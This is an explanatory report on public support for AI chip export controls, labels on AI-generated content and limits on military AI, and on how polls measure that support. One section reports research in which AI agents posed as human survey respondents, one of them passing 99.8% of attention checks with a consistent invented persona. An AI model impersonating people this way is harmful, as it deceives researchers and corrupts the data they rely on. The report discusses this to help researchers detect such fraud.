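# Public support for AI chip export controls, labels on AI-generated content and limits on military AI

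## The three instruments and what people are asked to judge

Survey researchers used to ask mainly how people felt about artificial intelligence (AI). Many now ask about particular rules, known as policy instruments. Three kinds come up in several countries: limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, compulsory labels on AI-generated images and other content, and international limits on military AI.

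The three instruments work in different ways. Chip export controls are trade law, which officials enforce at ports and in warehouses. Labelling duties fall on software companies, online platforms and sometimes anyone who posts a picture. Limits on military AI bind armed forces, and the stronger versions require other governments to sign an agreement. Survey questions often give respondents little more than a sentence about any of this.

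### Chip export controls

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, as training and running an AI model requires. Nvidia's flagship chip cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

Very few firms can make the best AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design them, but nearly all of these companies use a single manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on fast memory, most of which comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It also depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds these machines. A government that can influence these few companies can influence the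 world's supply. Huawei, which US controls cut off from TSMC, makes its chips through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of AI chips at roughly 6% in 2025.

An AI chip export control is a government limit on selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries or buyers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times. A seller first applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office, through an online portal described in the National Law Review.

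The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set two ceilings for chips going to China, a processing performance score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials presume that they will refuse a license for any chip that reaches either ceiling. They decide case by case on chips below both, including Nvidia's H200, provided the seller meets nine requirements. For example, the seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of what went to users in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, before they leave the country.

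The exporter files an electronic customs declaration of what the goods are, what they are worth and where they are going. False entries in these declarations are among the most frequent violations, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security also sends agents abroad to visit buyers and check that they use the goods as the licence allows.

Each of these checks can fail. In March 2026 US prosecutors alleged that three men had used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to get servers with restricted chips into China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes. Before inspections, the conspirators allegedly used a hair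 dryer to move serial-number stickers, then filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. One of the three, a contractor, has pleaded guilty (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The total amount of smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

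Sellers may spot diversion before officials do, but other sellers don't have to act on one seller's suspicion. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Singapore firm Megaspeed was reportedly put on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list in June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance in March 2026, would require exporters to report signs of diversion.

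Controls on one country also tend to spread to others. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The same rule covers rented computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A data centre anywhere in the world now falls under the licence requirement if it provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of processing power, equal to roughly 570 chips at the January ceiling.

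American law presumes that sales of the newest chips to China will be refused, allows sales of older ones under certain conditions, and applies in third countries to stop resale and rental. A question about whether to "allow" or "ban" chip sales to China therefore fits the system poorly.

### Labels, watermarks and metadata

"Labelling AI content" can mean three technically separate things, and each puts the work on somebody different.

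A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear without special software, such as the words "AI-generated" under a photograph or a spoken announcement before a synthetic voice. Either whoever publishes the material or the platform that displays it can add the label. The label disappears when someone crops the picture or copies it to another site.

A watermark here is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In an image, it consists of pixel changes too small for the eye to notice. In text, the model is slightly more likely to choose some words over near-equivalents, which creates a statistical pattern that software can detect by counting the words. The company that runs the image or text generator is best placed to add the watermark because it can do so as the content is created. Ordinary readers need a matching detector to benefit from it, and heavy editing or paraphrasing can weaken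 it.

Metadata is information stored with a file that records which tool made it, when, and what edits followed. The main industry standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a cryptographic signature that makes later changes to the record detectable. The system depends on makers of cameras, editing programs and AI generators to write the record and on platforms to keep it when users upload a file, though a screenshot will not include it.

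Metadata and watermarks together are often called provenance data. A platform can read this hidden data and show a visible label. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build generators must make the output machine-detectable, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them.

All three share a weakness that survey respondents are seldom told about. Someone who sets out to deceive can use a generator that adds no marks, so a missing mark doesn't show whether content is AI-generated. It is also unclear which content should count as AI-generated. Phone cameras already use AI to sharpen faces and brighten night skies, and few people would want a warning on every holiday photograph. A respondent who supports labels may be thinking of a fake video of a politician, an advertisement, or a novel that a chatbot helped to edit.

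### Military AI and human control

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) classifies military uses of AI by whether the system takes part directly in lethal force and how much of the decision people hand over to it. Software that analyses satellite images to find supply routes is low on both measures. A system that proposes targets for an air strike is closer to lethal force, but a person still chooses. Drones that jam enemy radio without waiting for orders are highly automated but kill nobody directly. A system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervention is high on both.

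Only that last kind is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Ship-defence guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx can already detect and fire on incoming missiles by themselves, so anyone who drafts a ban has to decide whether it should cover these guns as well as drones that seek out and attack people.

Many proposals rest on the idea of human control. According to Jungherr and colleagues, this requires a person who can understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result. They cite automation research suggesting that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is formally "in the loop" but may control very little. The phrase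 "human oversight" in a survey item could describe that officer's role or a far more demanding arrangement.

Limits on military AI differ in strength. Under a national policy, a government sets conditions for its own forces and can change them when it likes. A US Defense Department directive, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A treaty limit is an agreement among states to use certain systems only under shared conditions, such as human approval of each strike or a restriction to military targets away from towns. A full ban forbids a class of weapon outright. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines is the familiar model, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A single treaty can also ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

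A person can consistently want strict rules for their own country's army and reject a ban that rivals would ignore. Someone else may accept a ban if every major power signs, but refuse any restraint that binds only one side. A poll question about "limits on military AI" cannot distinguish between these two people.

### Costs, visibility and other countries

The three instruments burden different people. Chip controls first hurt the companies that lose customers. An American respondent will probably not notice this loss unless China retaliates or the respondent works in the industry. Respondents in Taiwan or the Netherlands are more likely to work in the industry, and those in China live in the country the controls target. Labels cost software firms and platforms some money, and they slightly inconvenience everyone by cluttering the screen and requiring people to mark their own posts. The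 harms from limiting military AI, or from not limiting it, are mostly conjecture but could be grave. Limits might leave soldiers facing an enemy with faster weapons, while without limits civilians might die because a machine mistook them for fighters and nobody stopped it.

Labels are the only one of the three instruments that most people will encounter in daily life, so they can remember a label they found useful or a fake that fooled them. Nobody sees export controls keep a chip out of a data centre in China, and military AI is nearly as remote. Jungherr and colleagues expect people to judge military AI using whatever broader beliefs they already hold about AI in general, machines that make life-and-death decisions, or the use of force. Answers about export controls and military AI are therefore likely to depend more on the few facts in the question.

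The three instruments depend on other countries to different degrees. The United States can restrict chips alone more effectively than most countries could, because so much of the industry depends on American companies, but it still needs the Netherlands and other allies to restrict chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt the American controls on these machines, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). A person can favour the controls and dislike pressing allies to adopt them. A labelling law can achieve much within one country's market, because a government can oblige the platforms that operate there to comply, though it has little power over a forger abroad. A treaty on autonomous weapons achieves the least without other countries, because its purpose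 is to restrain the other side as well.

### Worry, regulation, one rule, and its price

Reports of "public support for AI regulation" can be based on any of four things. The questions in this table are invented and use labels on AI-generated content as the example.

| What the question measures | How it might read | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI | Do AI-made fakes concern you? | Whether the person wants any rule |
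| Support for regulation in general | Should the government regulate AI? | Which rule, and who should run it |
| Support for one instrument | Should AI-generated images carry a visible label? | Whether support survives a cost |
| Willingness to pay | Would you still want labels if you had to mark your own posts? | Whether the person would act or vote on it |

People can support managing AI in general without supporting a particular way of doing it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) found that 82% of 2,000 Americans surveyed in June 2018 thought AI or robots should be carefully managed, but only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to do it. The figures are old, but the difficulty remains. People can agree to "careful management" while disagreeing about the rules, who should enforce them and what trade-offs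 to accept, because the phrase specifies none of these. A chip licence does specify an authority, since a particular government office is responsible for it.

In a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more favourable to its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest the reason is strategic necessity, meaning that a person who thinks AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it before an enemy does. The survey shows a correlation and cannot confirm that motive. Still, given this result, a high level of concern about AI should not be read as support for restricting military AI.

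Support for a single instrument also varies in strength. Researchers call the weakest form acceptability, meaning that people would tolerate or approve a rule if the government introduced it. This is weaker than wanting the rule, and much weaker than choosing a candidate because of it. Someone who calls chip controls acceptable may never have thought about chips before the interview.

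## How surveys measure support for an AI rule

To measure support for an AI rule, a pollster has to word the question, find people to ask, deal with careless replies and correct for those who didn't answer. Any of these steps can change the published percentage by a few points, and the wording can change it by far more.

### Finding the respondents

In a random sample, the pollster picks the respondents, and nearly everyone in the population has some chance of selection. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, draws home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer. According to its *Q&A* (2026), members of its panel take fewer than two surveys a month on average, for about $11 each. However, people who are selected may still not respond. Telephone polls typically get a response from fewer than 10% of the people they try, according to *Methodology*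 by YouGov, a large online polling firm.

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys for points or small payments, often after seeing an advertisement. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, but the firm chooses whom to invite to each survey so that those invited match the adult population in age, gender, education and other traits. Other firms set quotas, which are target numbers for each group. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used the panel company Dynata to recruit at least 2,000 adults in each of seven countries, with quotas for age, gender and education.

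Many polls about AI rules use opt-in panels because they are fast and cheap. Quotas make the sample resemble the population only on the traits they cover. People who answer online surveys for small payments may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and schooling, and quotas for age and schooling would not correct for that difference.

After the interviews, the pollster weights the answers. Suppose graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3 people. If 70% of the graduates and 60% of the others support a rule, weighting lowers the published figure from 65% to 63.5%. Real polls do this for several traits at once. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,023 likely American voters, weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential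 vote. It also adjusted for whether people had passed attention checks.

### Careless and false answers

An attention check is a question with a known right answer. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents what looked like a question about media habits, with a list of eleven news sources, but the text told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The researchers included people who failed the check in the main analysis, then repeated the analysis without them to see whether the results held.

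Ordinary checks miss many bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew test on 11,114 opt-in respondents in the United States. Pew added four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Of the respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four questions.

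These people tend to say yes and to click options near the top of the list, rather than answer at random. In the same survey, 7% said yes to ten or more of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. An earlier Pew study found 8% doing this on opt-in panels, compared with 1% to 2% on panels recruited at random. When Pew reversed the order of the answers on 13 questions for half the sample, an option gained an average of 7 points from being listed first.

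Respondents who say yes to everything inflate the support a poll finds for an AI rule. If they make up 7% of the sample and 60% of the rest support a labelling law, the poll will show about 63% support. Three extra points hardly matter when a large majority favours a rule, but they matter a good deal when opinion is close or the poll measures something rare. Pew Research Center similarly says that opt-in polls can match random samples on what all adults think about an issue, but have produced false results for young adults and uncommon behaviours.

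Bad answers are harder to remove than to find. Mercer found that dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut the share of habitual yes-sayers to 1% and more than halved the order effect. A commercial screening service did nearly as well but flagged almost half the sample. Keeping only respondents who matched voter records raised the share of yes-sayers to 12%, because many genuine people had refused to give their names and addresses, while many bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter.

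Pew bought its sample through a single online marketplace and set no demographic quotas, so its figures are a better guide to raw opt-in data than to carefully screened polls. But fraudulent respondents can mislead good firms too. A 2024 YouGov poll appeared to show that churchgoing had risen in England and Wales, especially among the young. The Bible Society, which had commissioned the poll, withdrew its report in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent respondents. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* quotes the firm's explanation that fraud distorts results more in hard-to-reach groups because there are fewer genuine respondents to outnumber the fraudulent ones. In the British Social Attitudes survey, by contrast, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024, as Pew Research Center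 noted.

### Answers written by AI

AI can answer surveys in several ways. A person may paste a question into a chatbot and copy back the reply, or give an AI agent the link and let it fill in the whole form. The most worrying possibility is an agent that has its own panel account and takes surveys all day without human help. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that researchers often fail to distinguish these cases.

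AI agents can pose as human respondents in online surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and kept its invented age, income and family consistent across questions. It ran on an OpenAI model from 2025, and newer models are more capable.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents in 13 samples to estimate how often this happens. In twelve of the samples, fewer than 1% of responses were probably not human, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In the other, from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%, though those responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of chatbots. The panel company Prolific paid for the study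 and supplied the detection tool. Westwood and Rothschild and colleagues have each raised objections that seem fair. Westwood says Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and hasn't let outsiders test the tool. Rothschild and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, say Westwood has withheld the code for the agent.

Respondents who get help from chatbots are much more common, though the rate varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded typing and pasting in a survey of 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI-written text from fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their measure covers only written answers, while most polls about AI rules ask people to tick a box, which takes less time than consulting a chatbot.

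A few fake respondents could reverse the result of a poll on a close election, but reversing a lopsided result would take many more. If 65% of 1,000 respondents favour a rule, it would take 300 added fake opponents to bring support down to half.

Some companies estimate public opinion by asking an AI model instead of surveying people. Pew Research Center, which has tried this as an experiment, warns that such estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research wants anyone who uses AI in a survey to disclose how many human respondents it had (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*).

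### The margin of error

If a pollster repeated a survey many times with fresh random samples, the results would vary by chance. The margin of error describes the size of that variation:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of respondents giving a particular answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, meaning that in 95 of 100 such surveys, the result would fall within this margin of the true figure. Pollsters usually use *p* = 0.5, which gives the widest margin.

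With 1,023 respondents, the AI Policy Institute's survey has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,023), or about 3.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

The institute reports a margin of 3.9 points, however. The difference most likely comes from weighting. When some people count for much more than others, the result depends more on those respondents and varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians call this increase in variance the design effect. It equals the square of the ratio between the two margins, which is (3.9 / 3.06)², or about 1.62, with the plain margin taken to two decimals. Dividing 1,023 by 1.62 gives an effective sample of roughly 630, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

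Not every pollster makes this adjustment. The Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) put most of its questions to about 1,250 people each and gives a margin of 2.8 points, which is what the plain formula produces. The survey used only slight weights, so the true margin may not be much larger, but the two polls' stated margins aren't directly comparable.

Subgroups have wider margins of error than the full sample. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 314 people identified with neither major party. The formula for a simple random sample gives them a margin of 5.5 points, and a design effect of 1.6 raises that to about 7. A five-point gap between these voters and Republicans could easily be due to chance.

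The formula also assumes a random sample. For an opt-in panel, the margin of error is accurate only if the weights have corrected for every important difference between panel members and everyone else, which nobody can verify. The margin also doesn't account for bias from bad wording. Asking a million people a leading question would shrink the margin to a tenth of a point but would not reduce the bias.

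### What the question format does to the answer

The simplest format names a rule and asks whether people support or oppose it. The result depends heavily on whether they can also answer "not sure". In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 60% supported the Chip Security Act, 15% opposed it and 24% were not sure. If the poll had not offered "not sure" and those people had split evenly, support would have been 72%. Excluding them from the calculation would give 80%.

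The Reagan Foundation asked about strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and only about 5% of people didn't say whether they supported or opposed them. The missing "not sure" option probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the question also described a different rule and trained interviewers asked some respondents by telephone.

Agree-or-disagree questions can overstate support because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, either to be polite or because agreeing takes less thought than finding an objection. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It could affect the answers Lundgren and Tallberg got when they asked people how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". A pollster can measure acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 70% of one half agree that AI requires regulation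 and 45% of the other half agree that it doesn't, at least 15% of people would agree with either statement. Asking people to choose between the two views avoids the problem.

This kind of forced choice shows which goal people rank higher, but the pollster chooses the goals and how to word them. The AI Policy Institute asked whether American policy should prioritize "keeping powerful AI technology away from America's enemies" or encouraging innovation. The word "enemies" probably draws people to the first option. The Reagan Foundation asked people to choose between preventing China's military from developing advanced AI and ensuring that American companies could sell abroad. Someone might choose security in both polls and still doubt that export controls provide it.

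In a two-step question, people give an opinion, hear a fact or an argument, and answer again. The Reagan Foundation found that 59% of Americans opposed leaving NATO, and that opposition rose to 65% after they heard that members had agreed to more than double their defence spending. The second figure reflects how opinion responds to that one fact. Opposition might have fallen if the interviewer had described the costs of the alliance instead. People who have just answered a question may also guess why the interviewer is asking it again.

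To test whether the form of a question affects the answers, a pollster can divide respondents at random and give each half a different version. Mercer describes a question about whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay in the United States legally. When "should not be allowed" came first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second. Because respondents were assigned an order at random, the order must have caused nearly all of the difference. The method needs a large sample, because even with 1,250 people in each half, a gap smaller than about 4 points could be due to chance.

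A public consultation survey gives respondents much more information than a single added fact. They read a briefing on a proposal and judge arguments for and against it before deciding whether they support it. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used this format with 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, and experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material. The results estimate what people would think after spending some time on the issue, but they are a poor guide to what people think today, since most of the public will never read the briefing.

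### Conjoint experiments and the marginal mean

A real proposal combines several features, and a support-or-oppose question can't show which of them people are reacting to. Someone who rejects a labelling law may dislike labels or distrust the agency that would enforce them. In a conjoint experiment, respondents see two invented proposals side by side and choose one. A computer picks the features of each at random, so over thousands of choices researchers can work out how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's chance of being chosen.

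Lundgren and Tallberg varied three features: whether a rule aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Each feature had two options, making eight possible proposals. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. After choosing one proposal from each pair, they rated both from 1 to 7.

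Researchers usually summarize the results with the marginal mean, the average rate at which people choose proposals with a given feature. For example, a hypothetical experiment might use 200 pairs of proposals for marking AI-generated images. Each proposal requires either a visible label or a hidden watermark.

| Proposals with a visible label | Shown | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Paired with another visible-label proposal | 100 | 50 |
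| Paired with a watermark proposal | 100 | 70 |
| All | 200 | 120 |

The marginal mean for visible labels is 120 divided by 200, or 0.60. The same method gives 0.40 for watermarks. A value of 0.50 would mean that the feature made no difference on average.

The marginal mean of 0.60 for visible labels means that proposals requiring a label were chosen 60% of the time, not that 60% of people support labels. When only one of the two proposals required a label, that proposal won 70% of the time. The marginal mean is lower because it also includes pairs in which both proposals require a label, so one must win and the other must lose. It doesn't measure whether people want any rule at all, since they had to pick one of the two. The separate ratings can show whether people like both proposals or dislike both.

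Marginal means also average over all the other features of the proposals. If the computer often pairs labels with an enforcement agency that no government would create, those unlikely combinations count as much as realistic ones. Still, the format has a clear advantage for AI policy because people must make trade-offs and aren't asked to agree with a statement.

### Answers from people with no opinion

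In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers on policy often changed, but the changes didn't suggest that they had been persuaded. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would happen if about 30% had firm views and the rest answered at random. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and made up an answer because they were asked for one. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

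Christopher Achen, another political scientist, disagreed. He argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability, because a person with a steady view may answer differently each time if the options fit that view badly. Both explanations are reasons to be cautious about polls on AI rules, which use short questions about an obscure subject.

Questions about technical rules tend to produce non-attitudes because most people first hear of the rule in the question itself. The AI Policy Institute described the Chip Security Act in one sentence about checks on exports and signs that chips were going to "banned countries or users". Someone who had never heard of the bill could still infer that it concerned security and that the buyers were undesirable. A "yes" from that person may reflect a sincere wish to keep technology from hostile governments, but it is weak evidence of their view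 on reporting duties for chip exporters, and a sentence about lost sales might change their answer.

Offering a "not sure" option lets some people without real opinions avoid picking a side, but others still pick one, and a few people with real opinions may choose "not sure" too. A better test is to ask the same people again some weeks later, or to vary the wording and see how much support changes. Few commercial polls on AI ask the same people again.

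### Reading a poll on AI rules

A poll's sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, so it helps to check who the sponsor is before reading the results. The AI Policy Institute, for example, advocates AI regulation, which doesn't make its results false but could influence those choices. It also helps to check that the polling firm exists and has a track record. *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026) reported that Median Strategies, an almost unknown outfit, admitted that year to inventing polls in Wisconsin and Los Angeles, and that some pollsters blamed the media outlets and poll trackers that had failed to vet them.

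A question's full wording matters more than the headline, because "support for chip controls" could mean support for a ban, a licence or a reporting duty. Support tends to be higher if the question includes a reason for the rule, particularly if it includes no reason against. The response options should include "not sure", or the pollster should at least report how many people declined to answer. If the published percentages leave those people out, readers can then recalculate them with everyone included.

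Question order can also affect answers. If the published numbering follows the questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents about three bills to tighten or oversee exports before asking whether chip policy should favour sales or national security. The earlier questions had put security on respondents' minds, and a pollster who began with jobs in the chip industry might have got a different answer.

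Finally, readers need to know who answered, when, how the pollster recruited them and what the weights corrected for. A sample of "likely voters" leaves out many adults. Results for small groups need particular care, especially for young adults on opt-in panels. In Mercer's survey, 10% of the people who said they were under 30 answered yes to at least ten of the 15 yes/no questions.

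## How wording, arguments and information change answers

A person answering carefully and honestly may support a rule under one description and oppose the same rule under another. Researchers call this a framing effect. These effects are a particular problem in polls about AI rules, because few people have an opinion on chip licences or weapons treaties before a pollster asks.

### Two kinds of framing

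Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Of those told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same result, 22% chose it. A pollster could similarly describe an AI detector as catching 90% of fake images or as missing 10%.

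Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over another. For example, a question about military AI might mention either civilians killed by mistake or soldiers kept out of danger. Both concerns can be valid, so someone who answers the two versions differently isn't making a logical error. Most wording differences between AI polls are of this kind, including those between polls on chip exports.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), explain emphasis framing with a simple model of an attitude:

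attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad the rule looks on one consideration. Each *w* is how much that consideration counts, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone rates a labelling law +4 for protecting voters from fakes and −3 for burdening free expression. With equal weights, their attitude is +0.5, or barely favourable. If the question opens with a fake video of a politician, the weight on protecting voters might rise to 0.8. Their attitude would then be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3, or +2.6, even though their ratings have not changed.

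People who know little about a subject may start with no reasons for or against a rule, so they base their answer entirely on the one the question gives them. Someone who already has ten reasons for and against the rule will usually change their answer less when they hear one of them again.

To be swayed by a message, people need to see how it relates to the rule, which can take some knowledge. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

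A one-sided message often has less effect when people also hear the other side. In the example above, an argument about free expression could make the weights equal again and return the attitude to +0.5. People who hear both sides can also compare the arguments and rely on values they already hold. The two messages won't always cancel out, since one argument may be better. But political debates usually have at least two sides, so an experiment that gives each person only one will tend to overstate how far opinion would move in practice.

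### The Maryland consultation surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives every respondent a briefing and both sides' arguments before their final vote. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the method a "policymaking simulation". The program revised the text after experts from each side reviewed it, and used a readability test to make sure someone with a high school education could follow it.

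The program has run this survey on AI twice. It questioned 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, publishing the results in March, and 1,202 adults, registered or not, in July and August 2025. Both samples came from opt-in panels. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the second survey took about 20 minutes and screened out people who claimed, for example, to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

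The briefing began with what AI programs can do and how they might help, for example by detecting tumours earlier. It then described harms that had already happened, including biased decisions and fake videos, and more speculative ones, such as AI programs that humans can't control. It added that some experts think the speculative concerns are exaggerated.

One proposal would require a label on any publicly distributed deepfake image or video (a realistic AI-made fake of a real person or event). Labels on videos would have to stay on screen throughout, and fake audio would have to start with a spoken statement. Entertainment would be exempt if the person portrayed had agreed.

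Another proposal was for the United States to work with other countries on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. AI could still find and lock onto a target, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. A United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons, and countries that didn't join would face pressure to ban these weapons too.

The survey gave respondents two arguments for and two against each of these proposals. The table shows the share who found each argument "very" or "somewhat" convincing, followed by the final vote. The 2024 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation (2024) questionnaire, which put each of the two proposals to two-thirds of the sample.

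| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels on deepfakes** | | |
| For: fakes can ruin a person's reputation | 90% | 84% |
| For: fakes harm democracy and markets | 89% | 83% |
| Against: existing laws already punish harmful fakes | 40% | 53% |
| Against: labels restrict free expression and are easy to remove | 53% | 57% |
| *Favoured the proposal* | 83% | 80% |
| **Treaty banning autonomous weapons** | | |
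| For: weapons without human control are too risky | 89% | 81% |
| For: nobody can know how they will behave in battle | 77% | 74% |
| Against: they are more accurate, protect soldiers, and rivals may not sign | 54% | 60% |
| Against: existing treaties already ban indiscriminate weapons | 60% | 64% |
| *Favoured the proposal* | 81% | 74% |

In 2025, Republicans and Democrats hardly differed in their support for labels (83% and 81%) or the treaty (75% and 77%). Independents were less supportive, with 65% in favor of labels and 63% in favor of the treaty.

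Majorities found both arguments against the treaty convincing, but a majority still backed it. 64% accepted the argument about existing treaties and 74% favoured the new one, so at least 38% of respondents, or about half of the treaty's supporters, did both. The same thing happened with other proposals. For example, 69% were convinced that federal officials could build their own bias into government tests of AI programs, but 79% still favoured the tests.

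So a person can accept an objection and still decide that something else matters more. Support for the treaty also doesn't depend on people never having heard the case against it, which a one-sentence poll question can't show. The 2025 ratings fit this reading, with 48% finding the first argument for the treaty "very convincing", compared with 22% and 24% for the arguments against.

The program didn't ask for a vote before the briefing, so we can't tell whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Support for the treaty might have started at 90% and fallen, or started at 60% and risen. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab (DDL, 2024) surveyed participants before and after a discussion forum on AI, and found that some opinions changed substantially while others held up against all the counterarguments.

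Respondents can also call an argument convincing without committing to anything. The scale had no neutral point, and most people who were convinced by the arguments against the treaty were only "somewhat" convinced. Ratings of arguments can change much more than support for the policy. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who agreed that existing laws were enough to deal with deepfakes rose by 13 points, while support for labels fell by only three.

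The order of the arguments may have raised support for the treaty a little. Respondents read one argument for it, two against and then another for it, so the last argument they read was in favor. For labels, the last argument was against, and support was still 80%, which suggests that the order didn't decide the result. But these are different proposals, and the program would have needed to randomize the order to be sure.

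The first argument against the treaty also combined several claims. People who found it convincing may have been concerned about soldiers' safety, civilian deaths, or rivals who refuse to sign, and these concerns have different implications for policy. The final question was also fairly easy to say yes to, because it was about whether the United States should work to create a treaty. Some people who said yes might not want their country to join if Russia and China stayed out.

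The survey also asked how acceptable each proposal was on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Although 74% voted for the treaty, only 66% rated it above 5, so at least 8% of respondents voted for it while finding it no better than tolerable. The vote had no "not sure" option, and it counted people who merely tolerated the treaty the same as people who badly wanted it.

The Program for Public Consultation describes the fall in support for the treaty from 81% to 74% as small. The seven-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, but some of it might be due to the change in who took part. The 2025 survey included adults who weren't registered to vote, and 31% of its respondents had heard only a little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with 25% in 2024. Support fell most among independents, from 78% to 63%, and hardly changed among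 Republicans.

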